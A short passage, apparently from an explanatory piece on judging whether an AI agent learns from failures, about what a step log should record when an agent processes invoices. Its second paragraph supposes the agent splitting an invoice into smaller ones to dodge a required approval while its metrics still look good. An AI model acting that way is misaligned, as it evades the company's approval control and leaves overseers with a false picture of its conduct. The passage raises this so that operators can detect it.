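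The log should also record the agent's context at each step and any changes to its instructions, stored notes or software. If an engineer learned from the failure and added the approval rule to the instructions between steps 4 and 7, the quicker switch for invoice C would not show that the agent had learned from it too.

All these measures can look good even if the agent breaks the rule. Suppose it had responded to the first failure by splitting invoice A into three smaller invoices and posting each one. The log would show fewer repeats and an earlier switch, and if the agent did the same with invoice C, the switch would also carry over. But the agent would have inferred the limit and used that knowledge to avoid the approval the company wanted. The operator therefore has to check how each invoice got through as well as how quickly.
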